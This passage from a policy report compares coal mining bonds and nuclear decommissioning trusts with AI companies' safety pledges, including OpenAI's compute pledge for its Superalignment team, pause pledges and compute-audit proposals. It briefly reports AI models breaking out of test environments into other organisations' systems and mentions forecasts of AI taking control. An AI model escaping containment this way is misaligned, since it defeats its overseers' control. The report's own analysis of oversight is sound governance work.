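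Peabody did something similar in its own 2016 bankruptcy, shifting hundreds of millions of dollars of environmental obligations to a subsidiary, Gold Fields, which became a trust that existed only to wind up its affairs. Gold Fields had assets of about $6 million and faced claims of almost $13 billion, including at least $745 million for environmental damage. If all the claims had ranked equally, creditors would have received about 46 cents per $1,000 claimed. Giving the environmental claims absolute priority would have raised their payout to only about $8 per $1,000.

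An AI company could try the same approach by leaving its safety pledge with one subsidiary and moving its models and chips to another.

A mining company can also transfer a permit, and the reclamation duty that comes with it, if the regulator approves. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Alpha had moved more than 300 permits to smaller companies since 2015. One, for the Love Branch mine in Kentucky, went to Lexington Coal in 2018, and Alpha was no longer responsible for the mine. State regulators said the mine had caused flooding at nearby homes, one of which was so damaged that its owner fell through the floor.

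Requiring regulators to approve permit transfers should keep permits away from buyers that cannot afford the clean-up. But if the seller is already financially weak, a regulator that rejects the buyer may have to take on the site itself. Some of Patriot's mines went to ERP, which abandoned its West Virginia sites in 2020.

ProPublica and Mountain State Spotlight found hundreds of mines that had been through more than one bankruptcy. In Kentucky, the median number of environmental violations at these mines was almost twice that at mines that had not been through bankruptcy, according to ProPublica's account of its methods. Repeated bankruptcy may lead to neglect, but badly run mines may also be more likely to go bankrupt.

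### Blackjewel

Blackjewel had grown by buying the assets of failed companies. Mary Varson Cromer of the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2020) calculated that it got 71 per cent of its permits from bankrupt coal companies. It filed for Chapter 11 on 1 July 2019 after running out of cash, and about 1,700 miners lost their jobs almost immediately. Their pay cheques bounced, and miners in Harlan County, Kentucky, blocked a coal train for weeks. Kentucky required newer mining companies to post a bond for wages, but Blackjewel had not posted one and the state had not enforced the rule.

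Unlike Alpha, Arch and Peabody, Blackjewel had no money to keep its mines open in bankruptcy, so it had to sell them quickly. In January 2020, Ohio Valley ReSource reported that 63 permits had no buyer. Another 157 had buyers who had not yet applied to take over the permits and their clean-up duties. Meanwhile, the idle sites deteriorated, which raised the cost of reclamation.

The liquidation plan dissolved Blackjewel. *Tracking mines in the Blackjewel Bankruptcy*, an online guide to the sites, explains that permits without a new holder would probably become void, leaving reclamation to the sureties and state bond pools. In These Times' *In Appalachia, the Mine Cleanup System Has Collapsed* reported about 200 abandoned sites and said it was unclear who would pay for them. In December 2023, the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia (2023) was still ruling on who had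 to restore some of Blackjewel's former sites.

Blackjewel's Wyoming mines, Belle Ayr and Eagle Butte, fared better. Contura had sold them to Blackjewel in 2017, but Wyoming had not yet approved the permit transfer when Blackjewel went bankrupt, so Contura, which was solvent, was still responsible for reclamation. In October 2019 Contura agreed to pay Eagle Specialty Materials $90 million to take over the mines and their obligations.

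### Reactor owners in bankruptcy

Money in a decommissioning trust is largely safe from the owner's creditors. They can claim only what the owner could take, which is at most the surplus left after decommissioning. The owner also remains bound by its NRC licence during bankruptcy.

FirstEnergy Solutions sold power in competitive markets from four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. It filed for Chapter 11 on 31 March 2018, days after announcing that it would close all four by 2021. The decommissioning trusts stayed in place, but the company had no captive customers to charge if early closure left the trusts short of money.

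The former parent, FirstEnergy Corp, could therefore have been a source of extra money. The first reorganisation plan would have released it from environmental claims, including those of governments that had not agreed to the release. Federal and state agencies objected, and the bankruptcy judge blocked the plan in April 2019. The bankrupt subsidiary then removed the disputed releases. It also needed the NRC's consent, because the reorganisation changed who controlled the licences. It emerged from bankruptcy in February 2020 as Energy Harbor, a separate company that kept the plants and their trusts.

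Energy Harbor never had to dismantle the reactors early. In 2019 Ohio approved subsidies for the two plants in the state, and the company cancelled the planned closures of all four of its reactors. The state repealed the subsidies in 2021 after a bribery scandal, but the plants stayed open. The case shows that the trusts survived bankruptcy, but it doesn't show whether they held enough money for an early closure.

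In the first of its two bankruptcies, which began in 2001, the regulated California utility PG&E proposed moving its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to a new company outside state rate regulation. The move would have made it harder to collect money from customers if the plant's decommissioning trust fell short. State regulators opposed the plan, and a 2003 settlement kept Diablo Canyon in the regulated utility.

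PG&E filed for bankruptcy again in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. Wildfire claimants could not take the nearly $3 billion in its nuclear trusts. Dismantling continued at its closed Humboldt Bay reactor, and the NRC ended that plant's licence in 2021. State regulators approved PG&E's reorganisation in return for stronger powers over the company, including escalating penalties for safety failures that could end with the loss of its right to operate.

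The wildfire victims had no fund set aside for them in advance. PG&E settled their claims for a nominal $13.5 billion and paid about half of it in its own shares, so the value of their settlement depended on PG&E's stock price.

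## What AI companies have promised to spend on safety

The best-known safety pledges from AI companies have no bond or trust behind them. Like PG&E's wildfire victims, anyone who relies on such a pledge depends on what the company can and will provide later. Few of the pledges name an amount. OpenAI named one in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI.

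Computing power, or compute, mostly means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Researchers can do little without it, and companies must divide a limited supply between safety research, building more powerful models and serving paying customers. A company's safety share is the fraction of its compute or research effort that goes to safety work.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune.

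OpenAI's promise is based on the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so compute it bought later does not increase the commitment. The timing is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The difference is large at a fast-growing company. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units a year, and its total supply doubles every year, to 200, 400 and 800. Over the four years, OpenAI would use 1,500 units.

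| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute used | Share in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 base, every year | 80 | 5.3% | 20% |
| 5% of the 2023 base, every year | 20 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 1% of the base for three years, then 17% | 20 | 1.3% | 1% |

Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all compute, as in the top row, but its wording does not support that. Among the other rows, one reading still gives safety research four times as much compute as another.

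It was also unclear who would get the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI introduced the new team and promised the compute "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. But OpenAI also said it expected many other teams to help solve the problem.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the 2023 base. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute,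 so the public promise had come to depend on his standing in the company.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports what Kahn's anonymous sources said. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. At the time, departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the documents. But only employees could see whether the company was keeping its promise, and these terms gave them a strong reason to keep quiet.

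A later New Yorker investigation found that the team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Tech Brew. If those are percentages of the 2023 base, they match the reading in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. On that reading OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver, although the team meant to receive the compute no longer exists.

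In 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over "a multi-year period", and that it was continuing to uphold this commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI did expect other teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, and "AI safety" can also cover work on the products it already sells. In its reply, OpenAI also replaced the four-year limit with a period that has no stated end, and did not say how much compute it had used so far.

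OpenAI therefore broke the promise as its own team understood it, but outsiders cannot show that it broke the promise as written. The written promise also becomes easier to keep as the company grows. In the example, the 17 units still due in the fourth year would take about 2 per cent of that year's compute.

An older OpenAI promise had a trigger, meaning a stated event or capability level at which an obligation falls due. OpenAI's charter required it to stop competing with another company and help it if that company came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks). Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, made this clause the main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary, Amodei discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger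 with such a rival. Microsoft's contract had weakened the promise before anything could trigger it, much as Arch Western's pledge of its assets to lenders weakened its guarantee to Wyoming.

### Pledges in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had broken out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

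- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The outside auditor is an improvement on OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which had no verifier. But the auditor checks whether the controls work, so a company could pass while spending very little on research into problems that its controls do not yet address.

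Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump planned to name an overseer and a committee of about ten people, and that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before.

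Opinions of the accord differed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Amodei described it as only "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The text allows for future laws, though *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls that reference vague.

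A separate voluntary arrangement from August lets the US government review the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the arrangement's terms, including the thresholds for which models it covers. Secret thresholds may work for the government and the companies, but nobody else can tell when a company has crossed one.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are more general. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed them in confidential talks. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ten principles call for caution with the most advanced systems, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe,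 honest and transparent by design. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) explains that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

It is unclear which companies have made a promise. Ditchley lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose people took part in a discussion, which commits a company to much less than signing the result. But LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that describes several of these companies as signatories.

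Earlier pledges to pause development went further, because several companies had said they would stop if their models came near specified levels of danger. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This lack of neutrality matters more for the reviewers' grades than for the finding that four companies had changed their policies, which readers can check against the published versions.

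The companies have a serious argument for the change. A firm that stops alone loses customers and staff, and if its rivals carry on, the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon. But that was also true when the companies made the pledges. The difference was that the thresholds were now closer, so the pledges had become expensive to keep, as usually happens with a time-inconsistent plan.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

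| Pledge | Amount | Trigger | Verifier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured by then | None; runs for four years | None | None |
| Earlier pledges to pause | None; development stops | Model nears a danger threshold | Mostly the company itself | None |
| Joint pause, as offered in 2026 | None; development stops | Agreement by rivals; danger level undefined | Required but not named | None |
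| White House accord | None | None; applies now | Outside auditor, for controls only | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | None | None | None | None |

Companies sometimes hold back without a binding rule. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and Altman said the company's approach "includes sometimes not training a model". Such decisions can be costly and sincere, but the company remains free to decide each case as it arises, aware of its competitors' progress and its investors' expectations.

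### Proposals that name an amount

A proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, would have companies devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety once AI reaches a stated level on an index of capabilities. Unlike any of the pledges in the table, it specifies both an amount and a trigger. If an outside body calculates the index, a company cannot decide for itself that AI has not yet reached that level. But a company tests its strongest models before anyone else sees them, so the index could lag behind those models.

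The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. The main example in its paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

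Their proposal includes an invented company's accounts before and after such a change. This version uses a cap of 20 per cent:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

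The cap frees 46 per cent of the company's compute, but only 7 of those percentage points go to safety and other non-capabilities research. Another 32 go to serving customers. This makes the cap easier for a company to accept, because it can sell most of the compute it takes away from research. The example increases every other active use by the same factor, about 2.7, but a cap does not commit a company to spending on safety, since the company could obey it and give all the freed compute to its customers.

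This company's safety share is at most 4 per cent, or 8 per cent if the misuse checks count, so a pledge of 25 per cent would require at least another 17 to 21 percentage points. If the pledge meant 25 per cent of research compute only, the target would fall to roughly 17 per cent of total compute. OpenAI's pledge shows why a company should put in writing what counts as safety and which compute the percentage applies to before the trigger arrives.

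*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, distinguishes limits that always apply from limits that depend on a condition, such as a model's abilities. If a cap takes effect on a set date, nobody has to judge whether a model has become dangerous. A conditional rule burdens the company less while its models are weak, but somebody has to measure their abilities, and the rule may bind one company and not its rival.

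Lifland also explains why the group would restrict research compute as well as large training runs. If a company only delays training, its researchers keep finding better methods, and those unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in ability when training resumes. Competitors might steal them in the meantime.

### Accounts for computing power

Someone has to be able to measure whatever share a company promises. The AI Futures Project proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company regularly reports what it uses its chips for and an outside auditor checks the reports. The website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the steps in detail.

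The company begins by logging every job in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. The entry for a research job records who owns it, which chips it used and when, and the code and data involved. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed into later training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep that customer's data. AI agents can launch jobs, so research entries also identify the agent that started the job and any further jobs or agents it launched.

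Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and gives its safety team 1,000 of them, each a third as fast as the rest. The safety team then has 10 per cent of the chips but only 3.6 per cent of the computing power, the equivalent of 333 fast chips out of 9,333. If a pledge counts chips, the company has an incentive to give its safety researchers the slow ones, which is why The New Yorker's detail about OpenAI's oldest hardware matters.

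The company then classifies each job, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute stood idle. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The line between safety and capabilities work is disputed, and a company can exploit the dispute by labelling research that makes its models more powerful as safety research. The strict rule suits a cap on capabilities work, but it would exclude useful research that serves both purposes from a minimum safety share, so the same accounts might need a separate category for mixed work.

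According to Lifland, an outside auditor must establish that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it says it did, and that it has no compute the auditor cannot see. The second requires an inventory of the company's chips as well as a record of their use. A company could report a perfect allocation for its own data centres while running its capabilities research on rented chips elsewhere.

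Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that with further safeguards auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, large promises would be easier to verify than small ones. An auditor could confirm that a company reporting a safety share of 25 per cent was giving at least 19 per cent of its compute to safety, but a reported share of 4 per cent would be smaller than the possible error, so the true figure might be zero.

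Finally, the company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure gives the overall allocation, the method, the rates for converting between chips, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Much of the audit therefore has to happen before publication. The disclosure also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

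The sample is a cheap way to guard against large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, there is about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^30) that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabelled. If only a fiftieth did, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, somebody has to recognise it from a description that the company writes.

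Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later in their financial reports or in filings that a regulator requires. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully if they are liable for false ones. But the scheme penalises lying, so a company that truthfully reported a safety share of 1 per cent would owe nothing under the disclosure rules alone. In 2023, such disclosures could have revealed within weeks how little compute OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting, but they could not have settled how much OpenAI owed the team, because the pledge did not specify the amount.

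## Which features of bonds and trusts carry over to AI safety promises

A mining bond secures work that the operator has promised to do. Several AI proposals would also use bonds or insurance, but mostly to compensate people harmed by an AI system. A company could break a promise to do safety research years before anyone is harmed, so an instrument that secures research has to pay out when the promise is broken rather than when harm occurs.

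### Paying for harm and securing work

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of a disaster to investors. The investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, the collateral goes towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

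The plan assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent of the collateral a year. Investors would want four to six times that amount on top for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so the coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14%.

If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Companies with better safety ratings would pay less, but each could save at most its $10 million annual payment. By comparison, Anthropic's bill for computing power and the facilities behind it was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The market could grow tenfold within years, according to AI Frontiers.

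AI risk bonds, a related idea, would cover harm from current systems. Each developer would define the payout event before selling its bond, and investors would demand a higher return if the definition were vague.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme closer to a bond pool. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its compute and its revenue from AI. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to watch their rivals and share safety tools with them.

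Friedman's main safeguard against recklessness is that the other companies pay only after the responsible company has spent all its own money. But Friedman would consider an exception for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, since its failure might set back safety work or hand its staff and assets to less careful owners. West Virginia had a similar reason for not collecting all of ERP's bonds at once. An AI company that expected such an exception would have less to fear from causing a disaster.

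None of these instruments pays out until somebody is harmed, so a company that skipped its promised research would lose little if no harm followed. After the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to pay, and Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. A bond that secures research can pay out as soon as an auditor finds that the company has not done the work.

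Trout's own proposal would charge developers in advance. Any developer training a model above a set amount of compute would pay the government an indemnity fee for each training run. The government would set the fee using a regular survey that asks experts and developers how likely various disasters are. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Because developers would still want low fees, the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee.

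The fees could help pay for safety research through a matching fund. If companies contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to a project, the standard matching formula gives it a total of

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If four companies each gave a project $1 million, the fund would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. It would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from a single company. The formula therefore favours research that several companies want but none would fund adequately alone, although companies could cheat by secretly agreeing to back each other's projects.

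These fees resemble the charge on coal production that pays for restoring old abandoned mines. They raise money for research, but a company owes them whether or not it keeps its own safety promises, and it gets nothing back for keeping those promises.

### Testing six features

The table applies six features of mining bonds and nuclear trusts to a promise of AI safety research. "Published" means that an AI proposal includes a similar feature, though for insurance or fees rather than safety research. "Inference" means that the application to AI is this report's inference from the mining and nuclear record.

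| Feature | In mining or nuclear power | What it would need in AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security before permission | A coal operator gets no permit without a bond | A permission that somebody can withhold | Published; inference for research |
| Independent holder | A trustee outside the owner's control holds the money | A trustee for money and perhaps for computing capacity | Published; inference for research |
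| Scheduled revision | Regulators review coal bonds and reactor funds every few years | Frequent updates, or a sum tied to compute | Published; inference for research |
| Staged release | Coal operators usually recover 60 per cent after regrading | Inspectors who can judge research | Inference |
| Protection from creditors | Creditors cannot take money needed for decommissioning | Assets that the company cannot take back | Inference |
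| No self-guarantees | An outside surety backs the operator | A guarantor independent of the company | Published; inference for research |

The United States has no general licence for training advanced AI models, so regulators have nothing like a coal mining permit to withhold. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could require catastrophe insurance as a condition of a licence. Under Trout's plan, a developer would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new frontier model.

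A check before every training run could work better than a mining permit. A company closing its last mine needs nothing more from the regulator, but an AI company will usually want to train another model, so the loss it risks by defaulting (*R* in the incentive condition) stays large. The regulator would still have to be willing to stop a training run, and coal regulators were often unwilling to close working mines.

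Where there is no licence, a company's suppliers might enforce the condition through their contracts. But their motives are mixed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing capacity to Anthropic, compete with it, invest in it and buy its models.

An independent holder needs to hold assets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market flotation, states that the shares giving the trust this power carry no economic rights. The trust can choose directors who favour safety spending, but those shares give it no money to spend if the board decides against such spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and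 employees together can overrule the trust.

A safety trust that held money should avoid shares in AI companies, much as the NRC bars reactor trusts from buying shares in reactor owners. According to AI Frontiers, a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds it describes would probably also make AI share prices fall sharply.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed sum would soon become too small. A trust equal to 10 per cent of one year's compute spending would equal 2.5 per cent of the next year's. After two and a half years, when most coal regulators would review a bond, it would equal about 0.3 per cent of annual compute spending. Trout's fees partly avoid this problem because they rise with the compute used in each training run, even between the yearly surveys.

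Releasing a bond in stages is harder to copy. A coal inspector can see whether the operator has regraded a slope and whether the new plants have survived. An auditor of safety research can check how much compute and staff time went into it, but no milestone shows that the research is finished. A trustee could instead refund part of the bond each quarter for work the auditor had confirmed, and hold back the rest in case a later check found that the company had mislabelled product development as safety research. Inspectors would need to understand both the research and the accounts. The NRC's inspectors lack financial training, while an AI regulator's inspectors could easily have that training but not understand the research.

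If the company cannot withdraw it, cash in a safety trust should be about as safe from creditors as the reactor trusts were when FirstEnergy Solutions and PG&E went bankrupt. Reserved computing capacity is less secure if the company has to keep paying for it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. If a company with commitments on that scale failed, its suppliers would have very large claims, while a voluntary safety pledge might give nobody a legal claim.

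The case against self-guarantees is less obvious for AI companies because some of them are rich. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and took in more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. But Peabody also looked strong before the coal slump, and companies can pass a financial test most easily when their guarantees aren't needed.

Companies may still prefer to guarantee their own pledges. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, predicts that if insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, major AI companies will turn to "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure their own parents. Google and Microsoft already use them. Trout objects that a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent. A captive that guaranteed a safety pledge would have the same defect as Arch Western, the subsidiary that guaranteed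 Arch Coal's self-bonds while its own assets secured Arch Coal's debts.

### A single pool of compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement, in which the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible means that any unit can stand in for any other, so an internal earmark is weak. The company can change what the earmark covers without changing the total amount of safety work.

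Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety, and announces a protected safety budget of 10 units. It fills that budget with the existing 5 units and 5 units of product testing it was already doing, without adding any safety research.

Outside funding can replace a company's own safety spending instead of adding to it. If a trust pays for 5 units of safety research, the company can cut its own research by 5 units and use those resources to train the next model. A pledge therefore has to fix the total amount of safety work, whoever pays for it. This is less of a problem for decommissioning trusts, because a closed reactor earns no income that its owner could divert from dismantling it.

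Checking total spending on safety requires accounts that separate safety from other uses. Gan reports that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute goes to safety, but that figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week. Compute audits like those the AI Futures Project proposes would have to become routine before a trustee could release money based on such a figure.

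A common pool of compute makes a safety promise easier to carry out. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several suppliers, so it could probably move compute to safety research quickly if it chose to. The bond is meant to give it a financial incentive to do so.

### How safety research differs from clean-up

Engineers can estimate the cost of filling a pit because the permit describes what the land must look like afterwards. Nobody can describe finished safety research that way, so nobody can say how much is enough. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, a proposal on LessWrong sets the share at a quarter of compute, and a group of scientists that Gan cites wants at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These figures are judgments about priorities, unlike the Pacific Northwest Laboratory's list of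 reactor parts and labour. A bond can hold a company to an agreed amount of effort, but the company could do all of that work and still have a dangerous system.

A default on AI safety promises would also be harder to repair than a default on mine reclamation. When a coal operator abandons a mine, the regulator can hire a contractor to restore the land. If an AI company defaults, outside researchers may lack its unreleased models, its tools and the staff who know how they work. With $1 billion from a forfeited bond, a trustee could pay universities and non-profit groups to study models that anyone can download. That would help with some problems, but it might reveal little about the defaulting company's newest system.

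Even finding good projects takes time. In an undated forum comment, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of people to assess grants had limited its technical safety grantmaking. When Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The field may have grown since then, but if a bond were suddenly forfeited, people would still be needed to spend the money well.

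The contract could prepare for a default by naming an outside team and giving it access to the company's models in advance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, so some access may be acceptable. A team already working inside the company could take over part of the research more easily than one that arrived after a dispute. Access would still depend on the company's cooperation, because a trustee cannot seize a research group as a regulator can take over a pit.

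#### Whether money can buy chips

Cash may not secure enough computing power when the obligation falls due. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI text processing appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each unit of computing power. A trustee spending a defaulting company's money might have to bid against that company for chips.

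Chips are still available at short notice, but at a higher price. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's short-term compute comes to $5.0 billion for a single quarter and costs more than its long-term capacity. A trust that planned to buy at such prices would need to hold more than the usual cost, much as coal regulators include an extra amount for bringing in equipment.

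The shortage of computing power might also ease. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, reports growing fear and exasperation among the lenders who finance the boom. If they lent less, computing power could become cheaper while AI companies became less able to pay for their promises, and a cash trust would be very useful. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. If Hutcheson is right, a trust would do better to hold rights to computing capacity.

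Such rights need careful terms. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's compute arrangements as conditional or open to termination, and either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A safety trust that relied on a contract like that could lose its backing if either side ended the contract. Coal rules avoid this problem by barring sureties from cancelling a bond during its term.

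#### Months instead of decades

A reactor owner may have 40 years to fill its trust. In the forecasts Gan cites, the median time from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts is between 9 and 18 months. A fund that filled evenly over five years would hold 30 per cent of its target after 18 months. If the dangerous period began without much warning, an AI company would need to have deposited most of the money beforehand, as reactor owners do when they prepay.

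Enforcement deadlines would also have to be shorter. The NRC gives a licensee 120 days after the end of the financial year to replace a failed parent guarantee. That is about 22 per cent of the period the safety research is meant for if that period lasts 18 months, and 44 per cent if it lasts nine. In West Virginia, the median wait between bond forfeiture and the start of reclamation was 67 months, far longer than either period.

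#### A rich company that prefers not to pay

Bankruptcy is the main danger in coal, but an AI company might break its promise because it is doing well. The cost of keeping the promise includes whatever the company could have earned by using the compute for something else. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, Forlini reports. Gan calculates that compute for paying customers made up at most 27 per cent of compute spending in the first half of the year. Combining the figures gives at least $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute that served paying customers:

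11.6 / (0.27 × 5.6) ≈ 7.7.

This is an average, and the last dollar spent on compute probably brought in less. Even so, a company that moved $1 billion of compute from customers to safety could give up several billion dollars of revenue. A $1 billion bond would cover the cost of the compute and still leave the company better off defaulting. To deter default, the bond and the other penalties together would have to exceed the company's gain from breaking the promise.

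A company with $131 billion could pay a large fine, so the threat of one could also deter it. The judgment-proof problem is therefore weaker here than in coal mining, and the case for a bond rests more on speed and certainty. The trustee already has the money and does not have to win a lawsuit while the company trains its next model.

### Committing before anyone knows what will work

A company might reasonably object that it is foolish to fix a safety share in advance, because nobody yet knows which research will succeed or how much compute it will need. Gan's model tests a version of this objection for a single regulated company.

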